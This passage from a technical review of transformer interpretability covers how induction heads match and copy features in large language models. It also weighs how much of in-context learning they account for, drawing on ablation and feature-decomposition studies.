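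Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that such heads use the same mechanism as those in the two-layer model, but with more abstract inputs. The QK circuit would use more than the preceding token, and the head would match and copy features of the language instead of exact tokens. They suggested two reasons why one head might do both literal and abstract copying. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general rule, as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Alternatively, the head might copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. They could not test either idea in a model with MLP layers, so the three examples are evidence only of how the heads behave.

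### The framework restated in features

Olah later put the hypothesis into a more exact form. His note "Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), replaces tokens with features. For any feature X, prev(X) is active when X was present at the previous position, and say(X) makes the model produce output that would activate X. The induction circuit then has three steps:

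1. A previous-token head reads X at one position and writes prev(X) at the next.
2. The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one.
3. Its OV circuit reads the feature Y at that earlier position and writes say(Y) at the current one.

If X is "the current token is 'urs'" and Y is "the current token is 'ley'", this is the original circuit. But X and Y could also stand for the meanings of words. The same three steps would then let a model follow an English text while writing its French translation, as long as later layers turned say(Y) into a French word.

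Matching a longer prefix adds a second pair of features. If Y came just before the current token, the head also attends more to positions two tokens after an earlier Y. A previous-token head can supply this information by copying an existing prev(Y) feature one position forward.

The note also explains that the 2021 eigenvalue tests could use token embeddings because the simplest features near the input of a small model are roughly the tokens themselves. In the middle of a large model, a table of tokens would miss any match between more abstract features.

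Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary ideas from a lab meeting, and this one reports no experiment. It also assumes the features are already available, as they are from the embedding in an attention-only model, but earlier layers have to compute them in a model with MLP layers.

### Splitting an attention score into features

To test whether a head follows these steps, researchers need to know which features produce its attention scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder approximates the stream at position i as

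x_i ≈ Σ_f a_f(i) d_f

where a_f(i) is the activity of feature f and d_f is its direction. Substituting this into the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j gives

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) · d_fᵀ W_QK d_g

Each term corresponds to one query feature, at the position that attends, and one key feature, at the position it attends to. The last factor depends only on the weights. The sum equals the score once it includes terms for a constant bias and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

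The expansion still works when there is an MLP layer between two heads, because the features describe the residual stream after that layer has added its output. For the same reason, the expansion doesn't show how the MLP layer produced those features.

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Anthropic had earlier graphed this prompt with the attention patterns frozen, so those graphs showed information moving from the first "Sally" to the prediction but not why any head attended to that token.

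The new method found two steps. First, some heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and write a feature for "the last token was 'Aunt'". Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query and features in the key for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Then other heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Their scores come partly from features for names in general and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles.

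To test the second step, the researchers chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two positions, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only the calculation of these heads' attention scores, the induction stopped and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, so this is causal evidence about what they match. The intervention needed so many heads because when some stopped attending to "Sally", others began to. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

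A head can also use several matches at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "the token after 'Mary'", and separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The table uses invented contributions to one attention score to show how this could work.

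| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature "after 'Mary'" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Literal induction contributes 4 of the total score of 7.5, and the match between categories contributes 3. If the head compared only one direction in the query with one in the key, the products along the two diagonals would be equal. They are 12 and 0.06, so the head must make at least two separate comparisons. Literal and abstract matching can therefore add up within a single score, which supports the second of Olsson and colleagues' explanations.

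The "Sally" example is good evidence that a large model uses the induction mechanism on features. Earlier heads move information about one token into the position after it, and later heads find it there through their keys. But the feature that the intervention removed, "this is the name of an aunt or uncle", is more than prev("Aunt"), because the model has to combine "the last token was 'Aunt'" with "this is a first name" to compute it. A neuron could do this, as the invented neuron in the skip-trigram section did for "keep" and "in", but Kamath and colleagues did not trace that step. They also left out the effect of position, which would matter in a text with several titled names. Since the expansion stops before softmax, it doesn't explain how other positions compete for the head's attention.

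### From MLP features to an induction head

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* does trace features back to MLP layers, but for induction on literal tokens. It replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders and used autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. In one of its examples, "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM.", an induction feature activates at the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M".

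The query contains features for "Web" from the first two MLP layers. At the first "M", the key contains features for "the previous token was 'Web'". These come mainly from head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads in the circuit for completing sentences with names. A feature for "M" from the first MLP layer supplies 35.0 per cent of the induction feature's activity, mostly through head 5.1. Seven other features, which indicate either "M" or any single capital letter, supply another 33.0 per cent. They come from the first attention layer and the second and fourth MLP layers.

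This is the standard circuit, except that the outputs of early MLP layers replace most of the token embeddings. It fits the earlier finding that later layers of GPT-2 small can work without the original embedding. However, a transcoder may compute the same output as an MLP layer in a different way. Recognising "M" is also much simpler than recognising a rhyme or the name of an aunt.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds similar evidence in Pythia 160M. It replaces each of the model's attention layers with about 6,000 small heads, of which 64 are active for any token. Each small head can write in only one direction. One of them predicts "you" by induction. Its query features have the form "the current token is X", and its key features combine "the previous token is X" with "the current token is 'you'", where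 X is a word such as "thank" or "with". Two of the model's original induction heads share this small head's function almost equally.

The query and key features are the ones in Olah's second step, although He and colleagues did not trace them back to the MLP layers. Unlike in the toy circuit, where the attended token has no effect on its own attention score, the score here also depends on that token being "you". Other small heads perform induction only for surnames, abbreviations or Italian text. Some of this specialisation may come from the method. Each small head writes in one direction, so a head that copies every token can only appear as many small heads.

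### Long and short prefixes

Large models have many induction heads, and they don't all match the same amount of text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* used autoencoder features to look for differences between them. The researchers trained each autoencoder on the heads' results before the output matrix combines them, so they could measure how much each head contributes to a feature. In a two-layer model with MLP layers, they found hundreds of features that each indicate a particular token comes next by induction. One feature for "board" is active on "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text. In a million tokens, this feature missed 68 cases of the pattern, often because induction favoured another token more strongly.

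In GPT-2 small, the features of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, whereas those of head 5.5 responded after only one. The researchers confirmed this without the autoencoders. On random text with one repeated token, head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would select, but with longer repeats this rose above 0.7. Head 5.5 gave about 0.7 with just one repeated token. The researchers also took real passages with a long repeat and replaced one of the repeated tokens, so that only a single token matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave 0.43. The WebM text repeats both "in" and "Web", which is consistent with head 5.1 doing most of the copying there.

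Induction heads can match longer prefixes without MLP layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found this in both induction heads of their two-layer attention-only model. In GPT-2 small, however, one head specialises in long prefixes and the other mostly handles short ones. These experiments measure attention and don't show how either head computes its match.

The preference for longer matches also appears in a larger model on ordinary prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in Mistral 7B over 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens. Averaged over all heads, a token that followed a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match, and a token that followed a three-token match received even more. For some heads, the second matching token increased attention about tenfold. When the recent text had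 not occurred before, the heads still selected an earlier occurrence, using information that the preceding tokens don't provide. This result is also about behaviour, but it suggests that the same heads do both literal and more abstract matching.

The autoencoders also helped explain how GPT-2's induction heads encode the position of the repeated name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to", which Wang and colleagues had left open. The relevant features respond to a repeated name that had earlier come before or after the word "and". The researchers tested this by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from altered sentences. When they changed all the names, added text at the start and added more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, 93 per cent of the effect on the logit difference remained, compared with 43 per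 cent when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

Ordinary induction would provide part of this information. An induction head attends from the second "John" to the token after the first one, which is "and" if John comes first in the pair but "went" if he comes second. So the head can pass on a fact about the sentence's structure through its usual attention pattern. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split GPT-2's weight matrices into simple components and found one in head 5.5 that performs induction and feeds head 8.6, one of the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. This finding adds detail about where the information goes, but not how the MLP layers helped build what the induction head matches.

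### Copying words instead of tokens

The heads discussed so far mostly copy one token at a time, even when they match something more abstract. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues gave a model a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. At the last of these, the model should be about to repeat the word. They took one head's output at this position and inserted it into a run on a text where nothing repeated. Then they supplied "w" as the next token and measured whether "ax" had become more likely. Inserting the output should make "ax" more likely if the head carries the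 whole word, but shouldn't help much if the head copies only the next token, "w".

To find heads that copy single tokens, Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment with random tokens in place of the word and measured each head's effect on the first random token. Few heads ranked near the top in both experiments. They call the two kinds token induction heads and concept induction heads. Token induction heads attend to the token that comes next, as in the toy circuit, but concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, such as the "wing" of "waxwing". A few heads do some of both.

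The attention pattern of concept induction heads does not fit the simplest version of the induction mechanism. The token before "wing" is "ax", so a previous-token head would write "ax" into the key at "wing". But for the match to work, that key would have to encode the random token before the whole word, three positions earlier. Either an earlier component carried that information across the word, or the head finds its target in another way. Feucht and colleagues did not decompose the attention scores, so their results don't show which.

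The researchers do have causal evidence about what the heads copy. In one task, Llama 2 received a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed them. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads of one kind with averages.

| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translations, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
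| Token induction | Fails | Still works | Still work |
| Concept induction | Still works | Still works | Much worse |

Either kind of head can copy ordinary English words, so removing one kind does little harm. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gave similar results, but removing token induction heads had a less clear effect in Pythia. The separation was generally weaker for single-token words.

Removing 32 token induction heads also made models paraphrase text they should have copied. Llama 2 kept the meaning of a long sentence but changed or reordered some of its phrases. Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

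Concept induction heads appear to copy meanings independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads, which encode the task, changed the output language but not which word the model translated.

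*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) supports this distinction with evidence from the weights. It adds up the OV matrices of the top concept induction heads and uses the sum to extract meaning from the residual stream. Doing the same with token induction heads extracts a word's written form.

Particular heads carry word meanings from one position to another, as Olah's third step requires, so concept induction is more than a similar behaviour. But the evidence covers only the OV side. Feucht and colleagues build on earlier findings that models gather a word's meaning at its last token, and they do not trace how the attention and MLP layers assemble it. Some of OLMo's strongest concept induction heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, which hints at how these heads develop, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

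### Fuzzy induction on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked for induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by examining their attention on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. In early layers, these heads often copied literally. In the middle layers, some performed what the researchers call fuzzy induction, matching opposites, corresponding items in two lists, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages.

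However, depth isn't a reliable guide to how abstract an induction head is. Olsson and colleagues found their translation head in layer 7 and their literal copying head in layer 21. In the models Feucht and colleagues studied, concept induction heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, while token induction heads were more scattered and more likely to appear late. The studies also define abstract copying differently, so their results may not conflict.

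One fuzzy head in Haiku responds to rhyme. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into features, the strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. They split the head's output in the same way, and the strongest pair was "the current token is a line break" and "say a line break".

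This head has the features Olah's account predicts. X is a sound, prev(X) marks the position after that sound, and Y is an ordinary token that the head copies literally, so all of the fuzziness is in the QK circuit. Concept induction heads are fuzzy in what they copy, so abstract features can enter through either of a head's two circuits. The evidence for the rhyming head comes from decomposing its scores on one passage, without an intervention like the one for "Sally". Luger and colleagues don't trace how the model derived the sound of "dream" from its spelling, or which head moved that information to the line break.

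They did trace a comparable step for a different head, which attends between places that don't belong together. In a text about Zambia, it attended strongly from the "Ivory" of "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position, which the later head read in its key. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit, but with information about a country instead of a token. So we may not be able to tell what a head matches from the tokens alone.

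Another head in Haiku copies much as an induction head does but chooses its target by relevance. In a multiple-choice question, it matches a query feature for "about to give the answer" with a key feature for "correct answer". In other texts, it uses different features that mark content as relevant. These are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head may be doing the same general thing in each case, but they checked only a handful of examples.

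Feature decompositions of single examples can suggest the wrong rule. A third head in the same study links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its features seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The features for the rhyming head could have similar exceptions that a few poems wouldn't show.

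### Following the features back through the MLP layers

A complete account would trace the features that a head matches back to the MLP layers that produced them. This is difficult because methods that simplify MLP layers make attention harder to follow, and vice versa. Transcoders give a simple account of each MLP layer, but two of their features may be several layers apart, with many routes through attention heads between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer, so there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes across five layers.

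Kamath and colleagues avoided this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. But their attributions through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also combined transcoders with autoencoders for the attention layers, as in the WebM example, but in Haiku the approximation errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the results.

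For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found that heads select the right option by matching a "correct answer" feature. That feature seemed to combine features for "1945" with features for the end of the war. Even with the method they chose, they couldn't trace it any further, because part of the input from other tokens was in the error terms.

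In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) study what heads match without using autoencoders. They compare how a head's queries vary with keys that match in a chosen property and with keys that don't, and the difference isolates the directions the head uses for that property. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B reads which box contains which object and must then say where the jam is. This resembles induction, because the model has to find "jam" and return the label that went with it. Some heads matched both the object's identity, using 9 or 10 dimensions, and its position in the list, using 2 or 3. Changing both in the keys moved most of the attention to another box. The researchers could also measure how much of each score the two properties left unexplained. But they had to choose the properties in advance, and the method starts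 from finished queries and keys, so it doesn't show which earlier layers produced the information in them.

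## How much in-context learning induction heads account for

Olsson and colleagues attributed nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models to induction heads. Models with MLP layers also have induction heads, but these might account for only a small part of the models' in-context learning. How much they account for depends partly on the definition, because researchers use "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

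### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and their in-context learning score compares a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. Most other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model completes a new example of a task after seeing several in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recommend calling Olsson and colleagues' score the token-loss difference to avoid confusing the two.

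An invented example shows how the confusion could arise. Suppose induction helps with one in five tokens at the 500th position, lowers the loss on each by 2 nats, and does nothing at the 50th. It adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 nats to the score, as much as the whole score of a typical trained model. Suppose the same model is also given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, "Cairo", isn't in the prompt, so an induction head that matches the colons can only copy "Athens" or "Beijing". Removing the induction heads would reduce the score to zero, but the model might still answer "Cairo".

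Few-shot tasks also differ in how much copying helps. Naming capitals is an abstractive task, where the model has to produce an answer the input doesn't contain. In an extractive task, such as picking the animal from a list of words, the answer is in the input. Classification falls between the two. If the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the right label has probably appeared already, and a model that copies either label will often be correct.

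### Removing induction heads from two large models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) with averages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

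Some tasks used artificial patterns with meaningless labels. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they were a repeated pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In others, it had to label pairs of words by category, for example "Foo" for a fruit and an animal. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Prompts contained ten examples for tasks with two labels and twenty for tasks with four.

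| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
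| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing induction heads lowered performance far more than removing random heads, and it brought Llama's accuracy on the repeated letters down to chance. In the two-label task, no word pair repeated the query's combination of categories word for word, so matching words literally would not have been enough.

On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. Removing induction heads that made up 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 63.8 per cent for recognising subjective sentences, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. For sentiment, the benefit fell by 113 per cent, so the model did worse with examples than it had without them. For hate speech detection in Llama, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing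 random ones. Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion that the ablation brings few-shot performance close to the level without examples is true for sentiment, but the model kept about a third of the benefit for subjective sentences.

They also tested whether the heads' effect came from their attention pattern. On the artificial tasks, they left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier, such as the labels after colons. With 1 per cent of Llama's heads blocked in this way, accuracy on repeated letters was 65.3 per cent, not much better than after removing them. In InternLM2, blocking 3 per cent of heads lowered accuracy more than removing them did (61.2 against 72.5 per cent), perhaps because a blocked head still attends somewhere and outputs misleading information. The heads therefore depend on attending to the right tokens, but this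 experiment doesn't show whether a head that attends to a label copies it or extracts information about the task.

Induction heads matter even more when the task is to continue a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic token sequences, removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

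### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads offer another explanation of few-shot learning. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then take prompts in which the example answers have been shuffled, so that the task is no longer clear, and replace the head's output with that average. The head's score is

P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, with the replacement) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

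If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. The average contains information about the task but none about Egypt, so a high score means the head carries something like "name the capital". In most of the models studied, inserting the sum of the averages from the top 2 per cent of heads into the model restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling.

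Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 full models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads of either kind, again by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had not used these tasks to find the function-vector heads.

The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores. But the scores are correlated, and the best function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each kind of head while keeping the top 2 per cent of the other kind.

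| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | In-context learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially | Falls less |

Each kind of head thus mattered more for one meaning of in-context learning. The gap between their effects on few-shot accuracy grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the effects were similar. The gap between their effects on the in-context learning score shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation changed that score much more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results of Olsson and colleagues for small models. They removed heads one at a time, with frozen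 attention patterns and no exclusions, so differences in method may explain the conflicting results.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in three newly trained models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. In each, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads.

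Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around update 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around update 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had shown strong induction early on, then lost it as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction, but some function-vector heads never showed much induction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so induction may account for some of the early gains.

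### Reconciling the ablations

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure best explains why their conclusion differs from the one reached in 2022. They describe the earlier evidence as coming from small attention-only models, but it also covered models with MLP layers. The choice of measure can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

A more likely explanation is how the researchers chose the heads. Crosbie and Shutova selected them by prefix matching alone, so their ablations probably included heads that also carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt selected heads the same way, removing induction heads also hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones. In the bigger models, the difference largely disappeared once they excluded function-vector heads from the ablation.

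Sparing those heads can also hide a contribution from induction. Suppose head X performs only induction, while head Z performs induction and also acts as a function-vector head. Removing both lowers accuracy by 20 points, and removing X alone lowers it by 2. The other 18 points depend on Z, but the experiment doesn't show which of Z's functions produced them. Yin and Steinhardt have shown that large models don't depend much on heads that perform induction without also being strong function-vector heads. Their result leaves open whether heads like Z use prefix matching when they help with a task.

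The two studies also used different tasks. Crosbie and Shutova used classification, where the correct label is usually in the prompt, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads could matter for choosing among labels but hardly at all for naming a country's capital. Neither study tests this directly. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two kinds of head in 12 models, but these did not include Llama 3 8B or InternLM2 20B, so it is still unknown whether pure induction heads matter for classification in those two models.

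### Training a model without rewarding copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model needs induction to learn few-shot tasks. Its training method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the text. If "Dursley" appears twice as "D", "urs", "ley", the second "urs" and "ley" stay in the input but don't count towards the loss.

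The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7 per cent of the tokens. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. This loss of copying came from which tokens were left out rather than how many, because a control model that left out equally many tokens at random still copied well. After 5,000 updates, the control repeated 93.5 per cent of sequences correctly, against 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

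HAPAX models still learned abstractive tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 34 of these tasks, with five examples per prompt. In the last column, none of the examples has the same answer as the test question. The stricter version of HAPAX also leaves out tokens that could be predicted from similar earlier ones, 52.5 per cent of the total.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Correct answer kept out of the examples |
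|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ordinary training | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| 1 billion, HAPAX | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| 1 billion, stricter HAPAX | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion, ordinary training | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| 2.8 billion, HAPAX | 25.2 | 30.3 |

The last column overstates HAPAX's advantage. If a task has only two labels, leaving the correct one out of the examples means every example shows the wrong one, which misleads a model that copies. On sentiment, the ordinary model fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent, while HAPAX rose from 17.4 to 36.8. Tasks where the answer rarely appears in the examples are a fairer test. HAPAX did better at forming past tenses (78.2 against 55.3 per cent) and plurals (76.6 against 63.9), but worse at capitalising words (59.0 against 78.2). On extractive tasks it usually did worse, often much worse. When asked to pick the first of three words, it was right 19.1 per cent of the time, against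 94.9 for the ordinary model.

By contrast, the in-context learning score rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as in 2022, but got worse during HAPAX training. When Şahin and colleagues scored the models only on texts where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. So the score mostly measures copying, and its rise early in training is poor evidence that a model has begun to learn tasks from examples.

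HAPAX also bears on the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads formed anyway and remained important for abstractive tasks, which both models began to learn at about the same time. This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require many induction heads to form suddenly, at least at this scale, though it might still require a few weaker ones.

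HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. Wherever the loss is counted, a token that has already followed the current one is by definition the wrong answer, so training rewards the model for finding earlier continuations and making them less likely. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the logit of the token that induction would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model. HAPAX suppresses copying more thoroughly than it suppresses the attention pattern, so the resulting model isn't quite one without an induction circuit.

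Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, using the same compute for every version. The models developed stronger induction heads but did not become consistently better at few-shot learning. On a set of 19 simple tasks, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer still hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained without extra repetition. The added repetition seems to have spread induction over more heads that could replace one another. Sabry and Belz did not spare function-vector heads, so their ablations have the same ambiguity as Crosbie and Shutova's.

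### What an attention pattern can show

The ablations described above all selected induction heads by their attention patterns, which Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge are only a proxy for the mechanism. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested how well patterns predict which heads a task needs. The study covers four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. One task is to complete sentences with the right name, the same task the GPT-2 circuit performs. Xu selected groups of heads by the patterns known from that circuit, removed each group and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

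| Heads selected by pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each of the three models depended most on a different group of heads. All three have induction heads, which belong to the circuit in GPT-2 small, but those heads hardly mattered here. The name movers in Pythia attended to the correct name, yet accuracy rose without them. Xu suggests that earlier layers had already computed the answer. A high score for the expected attention pattern therefore doesn't show that a head helps.

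Another of Xu's tasks looks more like induction. The model reads a prompt such as "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in" and must name the right city. Matching only "in" would give both cities, so a head would have to match a longer prefix. Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 13.8 points in Pythia, 17.6 in OLMo and about 6 in OLMoE, but in OLMoE removing random heads lowered it by about as much. In Pythia, Xu also removed the five heads that seemed most relevant because they attended from the end of the prompt to the correct city, and accuracy rose from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token, and they appear to have been interfering with the task.

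The comparison with GPT-2 calls for caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in only 57 per cent of these sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it nearly always did on very similar ones. Xu doesn't explain the gap. The study also has only one training run per model, so the differences might be partly due to chance. None of the four tasks is a standard few-shot task, so the results are more relevant to how researchers identify heads than to how much few-shot learning depends on induction.

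A model can also copy without the usual prefix-matching pattern. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising prefix matching directly during training. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences, because their heads read the information from a neighbouring position instead. Low prefix-matching scores therefore don't show that a model has lost the ability to copy.

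Prefix matching is thus a reasonable way to find candidate induction heads, but showing that a task depends on them requires an intervention. Xu recommends removing the selected heads one at a time, which separates those that help from those that interfere. This can miss heads that compensate for each other's removal, so researchers also need to remove heads in groups.

### MLP layers, size, depth and data

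The attention-only models relied on induction heads for nearly all their in-context learning, while large models with MLP layers don't rely on them for most few-shot learning. This difference doesn't show that MLP layers reduce the role of induction heads, because the two results use different measures, and the large models also have more layers and parameters and were trained on different text.

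None of the few-shot studies includes an attention-only model. All 12 of Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLP layers, so merely having them can't explain why function-vector heads matter more in the larger models. Within the Pythia family, model size, depth and head dimensions vary together, and any of them could be responsible.

Kapl and colleagues held more of these factors constant. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first had 36 layers from the start. The second began with 4 layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of its own layers. The third, a looped model, reached a depth of 36 with 28 distinct layers by using a block of 8 twice. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more of their few-shot performance and in-context learning score than the ordinary model did. In the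 grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original 4 layers. Reliance on induction can therefore depend on how a model acquires its depth, even when the data, final depth and presence of MLP layers stay the same.

Xu's comparison of OLMo with OLMoE comes closer to varying the MLP layers. The models have similar designs and training data, but OLMoE replaces each ordinary MLP layer with 64 smaller ones and uses 8 for each token. The replacement also greatly increases the total number of parameters. Both models have MLP layers, so the comparison can't show what happens without them.

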